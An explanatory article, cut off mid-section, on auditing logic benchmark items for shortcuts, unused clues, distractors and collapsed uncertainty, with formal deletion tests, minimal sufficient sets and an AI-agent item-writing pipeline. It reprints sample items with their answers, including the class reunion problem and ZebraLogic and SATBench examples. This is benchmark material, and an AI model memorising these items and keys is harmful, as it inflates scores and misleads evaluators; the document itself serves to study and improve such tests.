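# Checking logic benchmark items for shortcuts, unused clues and collapsed uncertainty

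## What a logic item is meant to test and how it can fail

A logic benchmark is a collection of reasoning problems with known answers, which researchers use to measure how well an AI model draws conclusions from stated rules. Many of the problems consist of a background text, which describes a small situation and its rules, followed by several questions. The background and all its questions together form an *item*, and each separately graded question is a *sub-question*. A correct answer does not always show that the model worked through the rules, because an item may contain a page of conditions while its answer depends on a single sentence. Benchmark designers therefore examine the items as well as the models.

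The most detailed record of such examination concerns a set of Chinese logic problems. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) first posted their paper on 19 May 2026 as LLMEval-Logic, and the rewritten second version, *HyperLogic*, dates from 2 October 2026. The two versions describe different datasets and procedures, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. LLMEval-Logic has 246 single-question items in its Base part and 190 multi-question items, with 938 sub-questions, in its Hard part. LLMEval, the team that publishes the benchmark, released about 80% of these items, and the Fudan NLP Lab keeps the rest private. HyperLogic has 195 Base items, with 922 sub-questions, and 100 Hard items.

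### One background, several questions

An item from the Hard part of LLMEval-Logic concerns a speaker who is deciding whether to attend a class reunion tomorrow. In shortened form, its rules are these:

1. If Xiaomai is definitely going, the speaker goes.
2. If Xiaomai is definitely not going, there is no important meeting and many old friends will be there, the speaker goes.
3. If the venue is near home and there is no important meeting, the speaker goes.
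4. If the reunion is crowded and Xiaomai is definitely not going, the speaker stays away, whatever the other rules allow.
5. If none of these rules settles the matter, the speaker stays away.

The rest of the background supplies evidence, some of it deliberately inconclusive. The calendar shows a client call at 3 p.m. that the speaker cannot miss, so there is an important meeting. The restaurant is eight minutes away on foot, and the organiser has added two tables, so the venue is near and not crowded. Three messages about Xiaomai point to different conclusions, and the item allows her status to be definitely going, definitely not going, or unsettled. "Many old friends" means at least three. Two old friends are certain to come, and two more guests go by names that could each belong to an old friend or to somebody else.

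One sub-question asks for every combination of Rules 1 to 3 that could apply. Rules 2 and 3 cannot apply because of the client call. Rule 1 applies if and only if Xiaomai is definitely going. So the two possibilities are Rule 1 alone or no rule, which matches the answer key.

The next sub-question is a *counterfactual question*, meaning that one fact changes, the rest stay the same, and the solver works out what follows. Here the client call is cancelled, and the solver must find the combinations of rules again. Rule 3 now applies in every case. If Xiaomai is definitely going, Rule 1 also applies. If she is definitely not going, Rule 2 also applies, provided at least one of the two ambiguous guests is an old friend. Otherwise, only Rule 3 applies. These three combinations (1 and 3, 2 and 3, and 3 alone) again match the key.

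A *world* is one complete assignment of facts that satisfies all the rules. (Logicians call this a "model", but here that word always means an AI model.) The reunion has twelve worlds because Xiaomai has three possible statuses and each of the two guests has two possible identities (3 × 2 × 2). Some items leave only one world, such as "Music Composition", a short example in LLMEval-Logic with six rules about four sections of an orchestra and the answer "horn and tuba".

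Questions about worlds come in a few standard types, which the table applies to the reunion. Only the row on combinations comes from the item itself.

| Type | Question | With the client call | Call cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | Does the speaker go in at least one world? | Yes | Yes |
| Necessary | Does the speaker go in every world? | No | Yes |
| List all | Which combinations of Rules 1–3 can apply? | 1; none | 1 and 3; 2 and 3; 3 |
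| Count | In how many worlds does the speaker go? | 4 | 12 |
| Unique | Is the decision the same in every world? | No | Yes |
| Has an alternative | Can more than one combination apply? | Yes | Yes |

LLMEval-Logic also has a question type called projection, where the answer covers one aspect of the worlds instead of describing each in full. The row on combinations is, strictly speaking, a projection, because it reduces twelve worlds to two or three answers.

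HyperLogic defines a claim as possible if some world makes it true, and as necessary if at least one world exists and every world makes it true. It defines a value as unique if it is the same in every world. If the rules contradict each other, no world exists. The usual textbook definition would then count every claim as necessary, because no world makes it false. HyperLogic counts no claim as necessary in this case, because it requires at least one world.

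Graders can score a multi-question item in two ways. *Sub-question accuracy* is the share of all sub-questions that a model answers correctly. *Item accuracy* is the share of items on which it answers every sub-question correctly. A model that gets four out of five sub-questions right on every item has 80% sub-question accuracy and 0% item accuracy. LLMEval reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 76.0% of the Hard sub-questions but completed only 37.5% of the Hard items. Scoring by item accuracy makes lucky guesses less likely to pass, but it doesn't help when one shortcut answers every sub-question in an item.

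### Two ways of building items

A designer can start from formal rules and generate a text that expresses them, or write the text first and formalise it afterwards.

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) takes the first route. Its program fills a grid at random, giving each of several numbered houses a resident, a drink, a hobby and so on. It lists the true clues about that grid, then tries to delete them one by one. After each deletion, a *solver*, a program that finds the worlds allowed by formal rules, checks that the original grid is still the only solution. The program stops when it can't delete another clue without allowing a second solution.

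Their illustration has three houses and six clues:

- Arnold is not in the first house.
- Eric is the milk drinker.
- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so cannot be in house one, and the last clue rules out house two. Eric is therefore in house three, with the cook in house two. Eric must then be the photographer, which leaves the gardener in house one. Arnold, who drinks water, cannot be in house one, so he is in house two, and Peter is in house one with tea. All six clues are necessary, because removing any one of them makes a second grid possible.

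But that guarantee depends on the question. If the puzzle asked only where Eric lives, the second, fourth and sixth clues would be enough, and the other three would be unnecessary. The method also always leaves exactly one world, so a ZebraLogic puzzle never tests whether a model can report several outcomes that remain open.

*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also starts from formulas, but each item asks whether a set of conditions can all hold together. An AI model invents a story and turns each part of the formula into a sentence, such as "either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz". The number of conditions controls the difficulty. Two checks guard against mistranslation. One looks for added or missing conditions. The other translates the story back into a formula and uses a solver to confirm that it is satisfiable if the original was, and unsatisfiable if not.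 The second check alone would pass a mistranslated condition that did not change the solver's result.

Puzzles generated from formulas can also contain unused clues. In one SATBench example, Carol performs in rock; if Carol performs in rock, Bob performs in jazz; if Bob performs in jazz, so does Alice; and Alice does not perform in jazz. These four conditions cannot all be true, so adding sixteen more would make the puzzle longer without changing the answer.

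Generated items have reliable answers that take little effort to produce, and their difficulty can be adjusted, but they tend to leave the reader little to interpret. The designer fixes the formal reading first, and the story then follows it closely. When people write the text first, a reader has to decide what "many old friends" covers or whether a missing record means that nothing happened. Zhang and colleagues chose this approach for both versions of their benchmark for that reason, though they concede that it makes difficulty and answer reliability harder to control.

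FOLIO, an older benchmark, shows how serious the reliability problem can be. Each item pairs a short text with a conclusion, and the correct label is "true" if the text entails the conclusion, "false" if it contradicts it and "unknown" if it does neither. FOLIO also supplies a logical formula for each sentence. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked 275 FOLIO instances by hand and found wrong formulas in 42.5%, ambiguous sentences in 17.8% and wrong labels in 8.4%. A solver run on faulty formulas gives a precise answer to a different problem from the one in the text.

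### Three defects

A *shortcut* is a way to reach the right answer without the reasoning the item was built to require. LLMEval-Logic calls it a shallow path. Suppose a wedding planner receives twelve notes about which guests get along and a thirteenth saying that everyone will sit in alphabetical order. The planner can now answer any question about the seating without the other twelve notes. The thirteenth note is a *master rule*, a single rule that settles most or all of an item's questions.

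An *unused clue* is a background statement that can be removed without changing the answer to any of the item's questions. For example, parking charges don't affect the choice of restaurant if the whole party is coming by train. Master rules often produce unused clues, as the wedding example shows, but items without a master rule can have them too.

A clue counts as used even if only a counterfactual question depends on it. In the reunion item, the identities of the two ambiguous guests don't matter while the client call stands, but if the call is cancelled, they determine whether Rule 2 applies. The clues about them are therefore used. Rule 4 affects neither of the two sub-questions described above, which cover only Rules 1 to 3, so it is unused unless another sub-question depends on it.

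A *distractor* is a statement that looks like decisive evidence but does not determine the answer by itself. An item may legitimately include one, because recognising insufficient evidence is a skill worth testing. However, the LLMEval-Logic instructions rule out a distractor if deleting it would not change the possible answers to any question.

*Collapsed uncertainty* is the reduction of several possible worlds to one. For example, a host who hasn't heard from an invited friend might order dinner as though the friend had declined, ignoring the possibility that the friend will come. A solver can make this mistake on a sound item, but the item itself can also remove the uncertainty. If the background mentions in passing that eight people sat down to dinner, that detail may settle a question about who might have come, even if the author meant to leave it open.

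### What a right answer leaves open

Suppose the question in the reunion item were whether the speaker goes if the client call is cancelled. The correct answer is yes, and a model would give it whether it traced all twelve worlds, read Rule 3 and stopped, or wrongly treated Xiaomai's status as settled. A grader who sees only the answer therefore cannot tell whether the item has a shortcut, whether most of its background is unused, or whether the model kept the possibilities open. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of altered versions of familiar puzzles, calls one form of this "fortuitous correctness", in which a flawed premise happens to yield a correct conclusion.

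In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so Friday is just the day he arrived. Nine AI models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, often inventing a trick where none existed. High scores on the originals therefore overstated the models' skill at interpreting riddles. The models ran without extended reasoning, so the gap may be smaller for models that use it.

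A wrong answer may be the fault of the item or of the model. For the reunion with the call cancelled, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 Plus each listed only Rule 3 and missed the other two combinations. The background explicitly allows Xiaomai to have any of three statuses, so the fault here lies with the models, which did not account for that uncertainty.

Another error in LLMEval-Logic is harder to attribute to either the models or the item. The first premise is that if someone watches the team Top Esports in international matches, the team T1 reaches the final. The second is that T1 does reach the final. The question, in translation, is whether it is possible to conclude that the person did not watch. The key gives "yes", because there is a world in which the person did not watch. All 14 models answered that the conclusion does not follow. Zhang and colleagues classify this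 as a confusion of "possible" with "necessary". But "possible to conclude", at least in English, is an ordinary way of asking whether something follows, and on that reading the models were right. GPT-5.4 Pro described both the world in which the person watched and the one in which they did not before giving its answer. When 14 models agree on a well-argued answer that the key marks wrong, the wording of the question is at least as likely to be at fault as their logic.

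### Two kinds of leakage

"Leakage" has two meanings in this field. Leakage inside an item means that the background or another question gives an answer away. If one sub-question begins "Since the speaker is certain to attend...", a model can copy that fact into its answer to the previous sub-question. A *leakage audit* looks for such giveaways and for shortcuts. It requires only the item and perhaps some solutions to it.

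The other kind is leakage of the benchmark into training data, usually called contamination. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) defines it as the presence of benchmark data in a model's pretraining text and warns that it can inflate scores. *BenchMarker* (2026) compares the problem to school exams, where teachers write questions pupils have not seen in order to test more than memory. The contamination check in *BenchMarker* searches the web for a question together with its answer.

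Besides exact copies, *Excess Separability* (2026) lists paraphrases, the documents an item came from, and later discussions of the benchmark as part of the problem. It also distinguishes memorising an item from exploiting it, since a model may have stored a question without the stored copy changing its answer. The riddle experiment found signs of both. Given the first 40% of each riddle, models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better they recalled a riddle, the more accurate they tended to be on the original and the less accurate on its altered version.

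The two kinds of leakage need different remedies. LLMEval-Logic keeps a fifth of its items private, which protects against contamination because a model cannot have memorised items that its developers never had. Keeping items private does not stop a model from using a master rule, which works just as well on a problem the model has never seen. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) similarly argues that replacing a benchmark's questions regularly helps it resist contamination but does not settle its construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

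## Testing an item with formal logic

Once somebody has translated an item into formal rules, a solver can compute whether a clue matters, whether one rule does all the work, and whether more than one outcome is possible. The translation is called an *encoding*. A dinner with four possible guests, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dov, is small enough to check by hand:

- R1: Exactly one of Ana and Ben attends.
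- R2: If Ben attends, so does Cleo.
- R3: If Cleo attends, Dov does not.
- R4: Ana or Dov attends (or both).

Suppose Ben attends. Then Ana stays away by R1, Cleo comes by R2, and Dov stays away by R3. But R4 requires Ana or Dov, so Ben cannot attend. Ana therefore must attend, and the only remaining restriction is that Cleo and Dov can't both come. Three of the 16 possible guest lists satisfy the rules: Ana alone, Ana with Cleo, and Ana with Dov.

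### Worlds, answers and scopes

In HyperLogic, Zhang and colleagues treat an encoded item as a *theory* T, which consists of variables with fixed lists of possible values, constraints on those variables, and derived terms whose values follow from the variables. Mod(T) is the set of worlds that satisfy every constraint. In the dinner example, Mod(T) has three members.

The answer to a question q is then a function of that set, F_q(Mod(T)). For "How many guest lists are possible?" the function returns the size of the set, 3. For "Can Ben attend?" it returns "no", because Ben attends in none of the worlds. For "Is it settled whether Cleo attends?" it returns "no", because Cleo attends in some worlds but not in others. For the same question about Ana it returns "yes", because she attends in every world.

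The function needs an exact definition, because similar questions can have different answers. For example, the dinner has three possible guest lists but only two possible numbers of guests, one and two. HyperLogic's modelling library counts distinct results by default and complete worlds on request. It represents an open fact by several worlds rather than adding an "unknown" value. If an encoder gave Cleo a third status, "unknown", the dinner would have five worlds instead of three.

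A counterfactual question has its own theory, T_s, where s is the question's *scope*, the assumptions to use in answering it. A scope can add an assumption, withdraw a rule or replace one. With R3 withdrawn, Cleo and Dov may both attend, and the dinner has five worlds: the original three, Ana with Cleo and Dov, and Ben with Cleo and Dov. The old conclusion "Ben cannot attend" depended on R3, so it no longer follows. A solver who keeps it will miss the last world and find only four.

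Replacing a rule is different from adding one that conflicts with it. Suppose a question changes R3 to "if Cleo attends, so does Dov". Replacing the old rule with the new one gives four worlds. If the encoder keeps both rules, Cleo can never attend and only two worlds remain. The solver gives no warning, because the combined rules are still consistent.

### Deleting one rule at a time

A clue is unused if deleting it changes no answer. Formally, clue r is unused if F_q(Mod(T_s without r)) = F_q(Mod(T_s)) for every question q and its scope s. The obvious test is to delete each clue in turn and rerun the solver.

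| Rule deleted | Worlds | Guest lists that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | |
| R1 | 5 | Dov alone; Ana, Ben and Cleo |
| R2 | 4 | Ben and Dov |
| R3 | 5 | Ana, Cleo and Dov; Ben, Cleo and Dov |
| R4 | 4 | Ben and Cleo |

Deleting any one rule changes the count, so every rule is used. Each deletion also allows Ben to attend, so the question "Can Ben attend?" would be enough on its own to show that all four rules matter.

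In *Redundancy in Logic I*, Liberatore calls a clause redundant if the remaining clauses imply it, so removing it doesn't change the set of worlds. A rule that is redundant in every scope is always unused. But an unused rule isn't necessarily redundant, because removing it can change the set of worlds without changing the answers to the item's questions.

The deletion test can miss clues that a solver needs, because deleting rules like R1 to R4 can only add worlds. The answer to "Can Cleo attend?" is yes, because Ana and Cleo can come together, and it stays yes if all four rules are deleted. If this were the item's only question, every clue would count as unused, even though a solver has to check all four rules to confirm that the guest list of Ana and Cleo breaks none of them. Deletion also can't change a correct answer of "not necessarily" or "not unique". Changing a rule can show that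 it matters even when deleting it has no effect on the answer. For example, if R2 said "Cleo attends if and only if Ben does", Cleo could no longer attend. The deletion test is more informative for items that also ask for counts, full lists or impossibilities.

Default rules behave differently. In the class reunion item, the speaker stays away if no other rule decides whether they go. As long as the client call stands, the speaker can go only under Rule 1. If the designer deletes Rule 1, the default applies in all twelve worlds, and the answer to "Does the speaker go in at least one world?" changes from yes to no.

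Defaults can also make one-at-a-time deletion miss redundancy. In propositional logic, which joins plain statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", a redundant set of rules always contains at least one rule that is redundant by itself, so deleting rules one at a time will always reveal that the set is redundant. *Redundancy in Logic III* calls this property local redundancy. Liberatore notes that it can fail in logics with defaults, where a set of rules can be equivalent to a smaller part of itself even though no rule follows from the others.

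### One rule that settles everything

Replacing R4 with "Ana attends alone" leaves only one world. Deleting R1, R2 or R3 doesn't change that world or add others, so all three are unused for every question about who attends. The new rule alone produces the same world as the whole set, which makes it a master rule. The uncertainty about Cleo and Dov has collapsed. The counterfactual has also become trivial, because withdrawing R3 still leaves one world.

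Rule r is a master rule if, for most questions, a theory containing only r gives the same answer as the full theory, that is, if F_q(Mod(r alone)) is the correct answer. "Most" has no agreed threshold. Questions that get the right answer even with no rules, such as "Can Cleo attend?" in the original item, should not count towards any rule's total. The definition is easy to apply to the count of guest lists in the original dinner. R1 alone allows eight lists, and R2, R3 or R4 alone allows twelve, so none comes near the correct count of three.

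An item can use every clue and still have a master rule. Suppose the altered item also asks how many guest lists are possible if the host drops the rule that Ana attends alone. The answer is four. Deleting R1 changes it to eight, and deleting either R2 or R3 changes it to six, so all the clues are now used. A designer who ran only the deletion test would approve the item, even though the master rule alone still settles four of its five questions.

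How the text is divided into rules matters just as much. An author could write "Ana attends", "Ben stays away", "Cleo stays away" and "Dov stays away" as four separate sentences. No single sentence would fix the guest list, so the item would have no master rule for that question, but R1 to R3 would still be idle. Liberatore notes that, in general, redundancy depends on what counts as one part of the rule set. By convention, HyperLogic encodes each independently meaningful assertion as one named constraint, so that a question can replace it or an auditor can remove it without disturbing the others. By that standard, R1 arguably contains two assertions, that at least one of Ana and Ben attends and that they don't both attend. Deleting either assertion gives four worlds, so both matter.

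The formal condition for collapsed uncertainty is that a quantity takes only one value across the worlds of a scope. Counting the worlds is not a reliable test for this. The original dinner has three worlds, but Ben's status is the same in all of them, so if the author meant to leave his attendance open, the uncertainty has collapsed there too. A single value can also be intended, as in ZebraLogic, where every puzzle has exactly one solution by design. The solver can count the possible values, but the designer has to state which quantities the item was meant to leave open.

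### Clues that overlap

Adding R5, "If Ben attends, Dov does not," to the original four rules leaves the item with three worlds, because R2 and R3 together already imply it. A deletion test at baseline would therefore mark R5 as unused. With R3 withdrawn, however, R5 excludes the dinner of Ben, Cleo and Dov, and the number of worlds falls from five to four. Zhang and colleagues check for such cases in HyperLogic. When they test an encoding by removing rules and a rule has no effect at baseline, they also check whether it has an effect under a counterfactual before drawing a conclusion.

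R5 does more damage than its redundancy suggests. The correct count with R3 withdrawn is now four, which is also the answer of the solver who kept the old conclusion about Ben. The question no longer separates recomputation from patching. R5 has also made R2 removable:

| Rule deleted from R1–R5 | Worlds at baseline | Worlds with R3 withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 |
| R1 | 5 | 7 |
| R2 | 3 | 4 |
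| R3 | 4 | already withdrawn |
| R4 | 4 | 5 |
| R5 | 3 | 5 |
| R2 and R5 | 4 | 6 |

If the item asks only for these two counts, R2 is now an unused clue by the definition above. R2 was necessary before R5 was added. At baseline, either R2 or R5 can be removed, but not both.

Liberatore calls a selection of the rules an irredundant equivalent subset if it allows the same worlds as the full set and contains no superfluous rule. The dinner with five rules has two such subsets, {R1, R2, R3, R4} and {R1, R3, R4, R5}. Rules that appear in all of these subsets are necessary, rules that appear in none are useless, and rules that appear in only some, like R2 and R5, are useful but not necessary. Deleting one rule at a time correctly identifies the necessary rules, but it cannot distinguish a useless rule from one that has a substitute.

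The same problem arises when engineers verify hardware and software. In *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman discuss tests that change one component of a system and check whether the system still meets its specification. They illustrate the weakness of these tests with two children, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time identifies no cause. They instead ask whether the result depends on Suzy's throw in some altered situation, such as one where Billy doesn't throw. They then give each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on that cause. Two simultaneous throwers have a degree of 1/2 each, and a hundred have 1/100 each. For the baseline count of the dinner,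 R1, R3 and R4 have a degree of 1, and R2 and R5 have a degree of 1/2.

### Minimal sufficient sets

A fuller remedy is to list every way of reaching an answer. A *minimal sufficient set* is a group of clues that entails a conclusion when no smaller part of the group does. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to build problems with several valid proofs. In one, Emma's right to enter a vault follows from her PIN, her fingerprint or the presence of a security escort.

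For the conclusion "Ben does not attend", the dinner with five rules has exactly two minimal sufficient sets:

- R1, R2, R3 and R4
- R1, R4 and R5

R1 and R4 are in both sets, so deleting either changes the answer. R2, R3 and R5 are each in only one set, so deleting any one of them leaves the answer unchanged. The sets also show how a solver could take a shortcut, which the deletion test cannot show. If the author wanted the question to test a chain of reasoning through Cleo, a solver could use R5 to avoid that chain. If Ben attended, R1 would exclude Ana and R5 would exclude Dov, but R4 forbids excluding both.

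Solvers usually search for such sets by contradiction. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. To explain a conclusion, the solver assumes its opposite and looks for a *minimal unsatisfiable subset*, a group of constraints that cannot all hold but would be consistent if any one were removed. "Ben attends", R1, R2, R3 and R4 form such a subset. Removing "Ben attends" leaves four rules that are a minimal sufficient set for his absence.

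Sufficient sets also determine which deletions would let Ben in. A designer has to remove at least one rule from every set, so the smallest choices are R1 alone, R4 alone, R2 with R5, or R3 with R5. This relation, known as hitting-set duality, works in both directions. The algorithms in *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023) use it to find the cheapest explanation without listing them all. (A CSP is a constraint satisfaction problem, and the dinner is one.)

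Searching for irredundant subsets can take a lot of computation because there can be so many of them. Liberatore gives a set of four clauses with two irredundant equivalent subsets, then combines n independent copies to get 2ⁿ such subsets. Twenty copies have only 80 clauses but more than a million of these subsets. Deciding whether a clause is necessary takes one logical check, but deciding whether it belongs to any irredundant subset can require checking many subsets. These are worst cases, and an item with a few dozen clues may be far easier. LogicGraph largely avoids the search by building each problem backwards from its conclusion, which provides a list of all its proofs (between 2 and 19 per problem) in advance, but authors who write the text first don't have such a list.

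Deleting clues in pairs is a sensible compromise. Thirty clues form 435 pairs, a modest number of solver runs per scope. Pairwise deletion would have caught the overlap between R2 and R5, but it would miss overlaps among three clues. Liberatore gives an example in which three differently worded clauses have the same meaning, so any two of them can be deleted but not all three.

AI models cannot yet dependably replace the search. HyperLogic-Hard includes questions whose answers are sets of this kind, and seven models attempted them with access to code and solvers. On questions about minimal explanation cores, which are minimal unsatisfiable subsets of conflicting rules, the models averaged 15.3%, the lowest average for any strategy used to make items hard. On minimal sufficient sets they averaged 31.1%, or 35.1% when they also had the modelling library. A proposed set is much easier to check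 than to find. A solver confirms that the set entails the conclusion and that it no longer does when any one member is removed.

Bruun and Smart (2025), in *MultiZebraLogic*, trim their clues one at a time, much as ZebraLogic does, and so does the generator in *The Bicameral Model* (2026). The resulting clue sets are only *locally minimal*, meaning that no single clue can be removed but a different selection might have been shorter. The only task in *The Bicameral Model* is to produce the complete solution table, so every remaining clue is needed.

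This kind of trimming is risky for items with counterfactual questions. A program that trims the five dinner rules may remove R2 or R5, depending on which it tries first. Either way, the result has four rules and the same three worlds. But if R3 is withdrawn, the version that kept R2 has five worlds and the version that kept R5 has four. Liberatore warns of the same effect in knowledge bases, where the same update can produce completely different results from equivalent starting points. A designer should therefore write the counterfactual questions first and test each deletion in all the questions' scopes before trimming.

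### Distractors

Suppose the dinner item also mentions that Ben has already bought wine for the evening. This detail imposes no condition on the guest list, so the solver's theory is the same with or without it, though a hasty reader may take it as evidence that Ben will come. A pure distractor like this is meant to fail the deletion test, but padding fails it too, so the result can't be used to tell them apart.

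Such statements can still make a puzzle harder. Bruun and Smart added five "red herrings" to grid puzzles, for example that the handball player knows snails are molluscs, or that a person with glasses doesn't live in house 1 when glasses play no part in the solution. On puzzles about Danish open sandwiches, with four objects and five attributes for each, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 15 percentage points (standard error 7). The average fall over all the puzzle sizes they tested was only about 3 points, because small puzzles remained easy. They found little effect on the weaker GPT-4o mini.

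*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) describes a similar pattern. Its two best models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did significantly better on 8×8 puzzles without distracting clues than on 6×6 and 7×7 puzzles with them. This comparison is less controlled because the puzzles also differed in size, and the paper suggests that the models may have seen many puzzles without distracting clues in training. All these models are old, and irrelevant clues may not affect newer ones in the same way. In the HyperLogic paper, three 2026 models score between 98.5% and 100% on a sample of ZebraLogic.

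LLMEval-Logic requires more of its distractors, and its instructions treat one as shallow if deleting it changes no question's solution space. Taken literally, that rules out the wine and every other pure distractor, because a statement whose deletion changes the set of worlds is a constraint. It can also rule out passages that test the weighing of inconclusive evidence, which the benchmark is meant to include. In the reunion item, for example, three messages about Xiaomai point in different directions. As long as the text separately allows her all three statuses, the messages exclude nothing, and deleting them leaves the same twelve worlds.

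Under the same instructions, distractors should change "exclusion paths", a term the instructions do not define. If a path is a valid derivation, the wine does not meet this requirement, because it belongs to no minimal sufficient set and so changes no derivation. If a path is the sequence of steps a solver actually goes through, the wine may well change it, since a reader has to consider Ben's purchase and reject it. No computation on the encoding can establish this, because it is a fact about readers.

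A distractor can satisfy the deletion rule only if it is a real constraint that misleads on one question and matters for another. R2 in the original dinner, "if Ben attends, so does Cleo", is an example. It is the only rule that could require Cleo to come, so someone asked whether she attends may rely on it. It doesn't settle the question, because Ben cannot attend, but deleting it changes the number of guest lists from three to four. Wu and colleagues describe the same property in LogicGraph, where a premise can be crucial to one proof and a distraction from another. The LLMEval-Logic instructions should probably request distractors of this kind. HyperLogic uses the looser definition given earlier, which admits both R2 and the wine, so a reviewer has to judge by reading whether a pure distractor is worth having.

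### What a solver cannot show

A solver can prove that a shortcut exists, but not that anyone uses it. The route to Ben's absence through R5 needs three rules instead of the original four, but the size of a proof is a poor measure of how easy people find it. Foschini and colleagues show two explanations for the same Sudoku cell, one with four known digits and three constraints, and the other with eight known digits and one constraint. They consider the larger explanation easier to understand.

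*Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen and Paper Puzzles* (2021) treats small minimal unsatisfiable subsets (MUSes) as a reasonable stand-in for the steps that players take. It also discusses the limits of that assumption, citing earlier work which holds that ease of understanding is subjective and varies with the type of puzzle. *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems* (2020) found that redundant rules sometimes allow an explanation to use several simple steps where a minimal explanation needs a single complex one. So an author might reasonably keep a clue like R5 to make an item easier to follow, provided that the shorter route doesn't defeat the purpose of the question. Researchers have to study an AI model itself to learn which route it uses, for instance by deleting clues from its prompt.

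A solver also cannot confirm that the encoding matches the text. Suppose R4 had said only "Ana or Dov attends", without "or both". A reader who takes "or" to exclude both would rule out the guest list of Ana and Dov and count two possible lists, while a reader who allows both would count three. Under either reading, deleting any of the four rules changes the count, so the item passes the deletion test.

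Larger items create more opportunities for such slips. One HyperLogic-Hard item has a rule that payments must not reduce a balance below a frozen amount. DeepSeek V4 Pro, using the modelling library, wrote code that applied the limit only to batches with at least one early payment. The solver returned a count of 63,092, but the reference answer is 55,002.

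## Reviewing an item before anyone answers it

A reader can catch some faults that a solver cannot, such as the ambiguous "or" in the dinner example. In review by reading, a person or an AI model judges an item's design from its text before anyone answers the questions. In both versions of their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues give this job to an AI model, the *reviewer*, and other agents handle the answers later.

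### Who writes the item

The reviewer is one of several AI models that work in sequence, each with its own instructions. LLMEval lists five roles for LLMEval-Logic: decider, proposer, reviewer, answerer and verifier. Together, the models turn a single-question item that models already answer well into a harder item with several questions. HyperLogic starts from 228 single-question problems written by undergraduates who had taken courses in logic. The HyperLogic writing process ends with the reviewer because solvers compute the answers afterwards.

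The decider explains why the original problem is too easy and plans the rewrite, but writes none of the text. In HyperLogic it must also list the shallow paths and mistakes it expects from models. A background proposer then writes the whole background, and a question proposer writes questions for it. The HyperLogic question proposer sees the plan but not the original problem, and Zhang and colleagues instruct it to trust the background wherever the plan and background conflict. For example, if a clue rules out a suspect in the plan but not in the background, the question proposer may not write a question that relies on the clue doing so.

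The background proposer also fills in a *dependency table*. Each row names a clue, explains why it matters and lists the questions it feeds. For the two sub-questions of the class reunion item described earlier, such a table might look like this:

| Clue | Why it matters | Questions it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Client call at 3 p.m. | Rules 2 and 3 cannot apply while it stands | Combinations now; combinations if the call is cancelled |
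| Xiaomai's status is open | Rule 1 applies only if she is definitely going | Both |
| Two guests with ambiguous names | They can decide whether "many old friends" will be there | Combinations if the call is cancelled |

The question proposer starts from the questions instead and lists the clues each one depends on. Comparing these lists with the table is a quick first check, since a clue that appears in the table but in no question's list may be unused.

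However, the table covers only the most important dependencies, so an unused clue will often be missing from it rather than appear as an empty row. For example, Rule 4 of the reunion item affects neither of these two questions and does not appear above. A reviewer would notice the omission only by comparing the table with the background sentence by sentence. The same model also wrote both the background and the table, so the table records each clue's intended role.

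### Six ways to make an item harder

The decider chooses from a list of strategies. LLMEval-Logic lists six, and HyperLogic uses the same six for its Base items. Each strategy has a genuine form and a false form that only looks like it. Zhang and colleagues warn their agents about the false forms.

*Branching* replaces one chain of inference with several routes that the solver has to compare. HyperLogic gives the example of alternative ways to qualify for something that depend on overlapping time windows and different evidence. An item only appears to branch if its added rules do not interact. For example, if visitors may enter with a badge or an escort, and the solver is then told that the visitor has a badge, the escort route can be ignored. When a reviewer finds this fault, the instructions call for repairing the connections between clues, since adding a few rules would not help.

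A *distractor* looks like decisive evidence but doesn't settle the answer. A solver can ignore a false distractor without losing anything. The difference between a real distractor and a false one is hard to state exactly, as the earlier discussion of the deletion test showed.

*Richer output* means asking for a full list, a count or a check for alternatives where the original problem asked for one fact. This is meant to force a complete search, but it doesn't if the solver can stop at the first solution, for example because the rules allow only one. It can also fail if the text doesn't define which candidates are possible. For example, a solver can't count the possible guest lists for a dinner if the text doesn't say whether uninvited people may come.

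An item has *genuine uncertainty* when the evidence is compatible with several outcomes. The uncertainty is false when several outcomes remain possible because the rules have a gap. The prompts emphasize this fault more than any other.

A *counterfactual variant* adds a "what if" question. "If the train left ten minutes later, when would it arrive?" has this form, but a solver can answer it by adding ten minutes to the old arrival time, which Zhang and colleagues call local patching. A genuine counterfactual requires the solver to work out the possibilities again, as when cancelling the client call makes Rules 2 and 3 relevant again.

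*Alias and coreference variation* means referring to the same person or thing by different names, abbreviations or descriptions. If one rule is that the treasurer will not sit with Ben and another sentence identifies Cleo as the treasurer, the solver needs both to infer that Cleo will not sit with Ben. A nickname that appears in no rule adds nothing to the reasoning.

HyperLogic's Hard items drop the last two strategies, keep the other four, and add sixteen that are more demanding. Some of the new strategies directly require finding minimal sets of clues or rules.

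With most of these strategies, the two forms can look identical on the page because they differ in how the clue or question affects the answers, so reviewing them is harder than proofreading.

### What the reviewer checks

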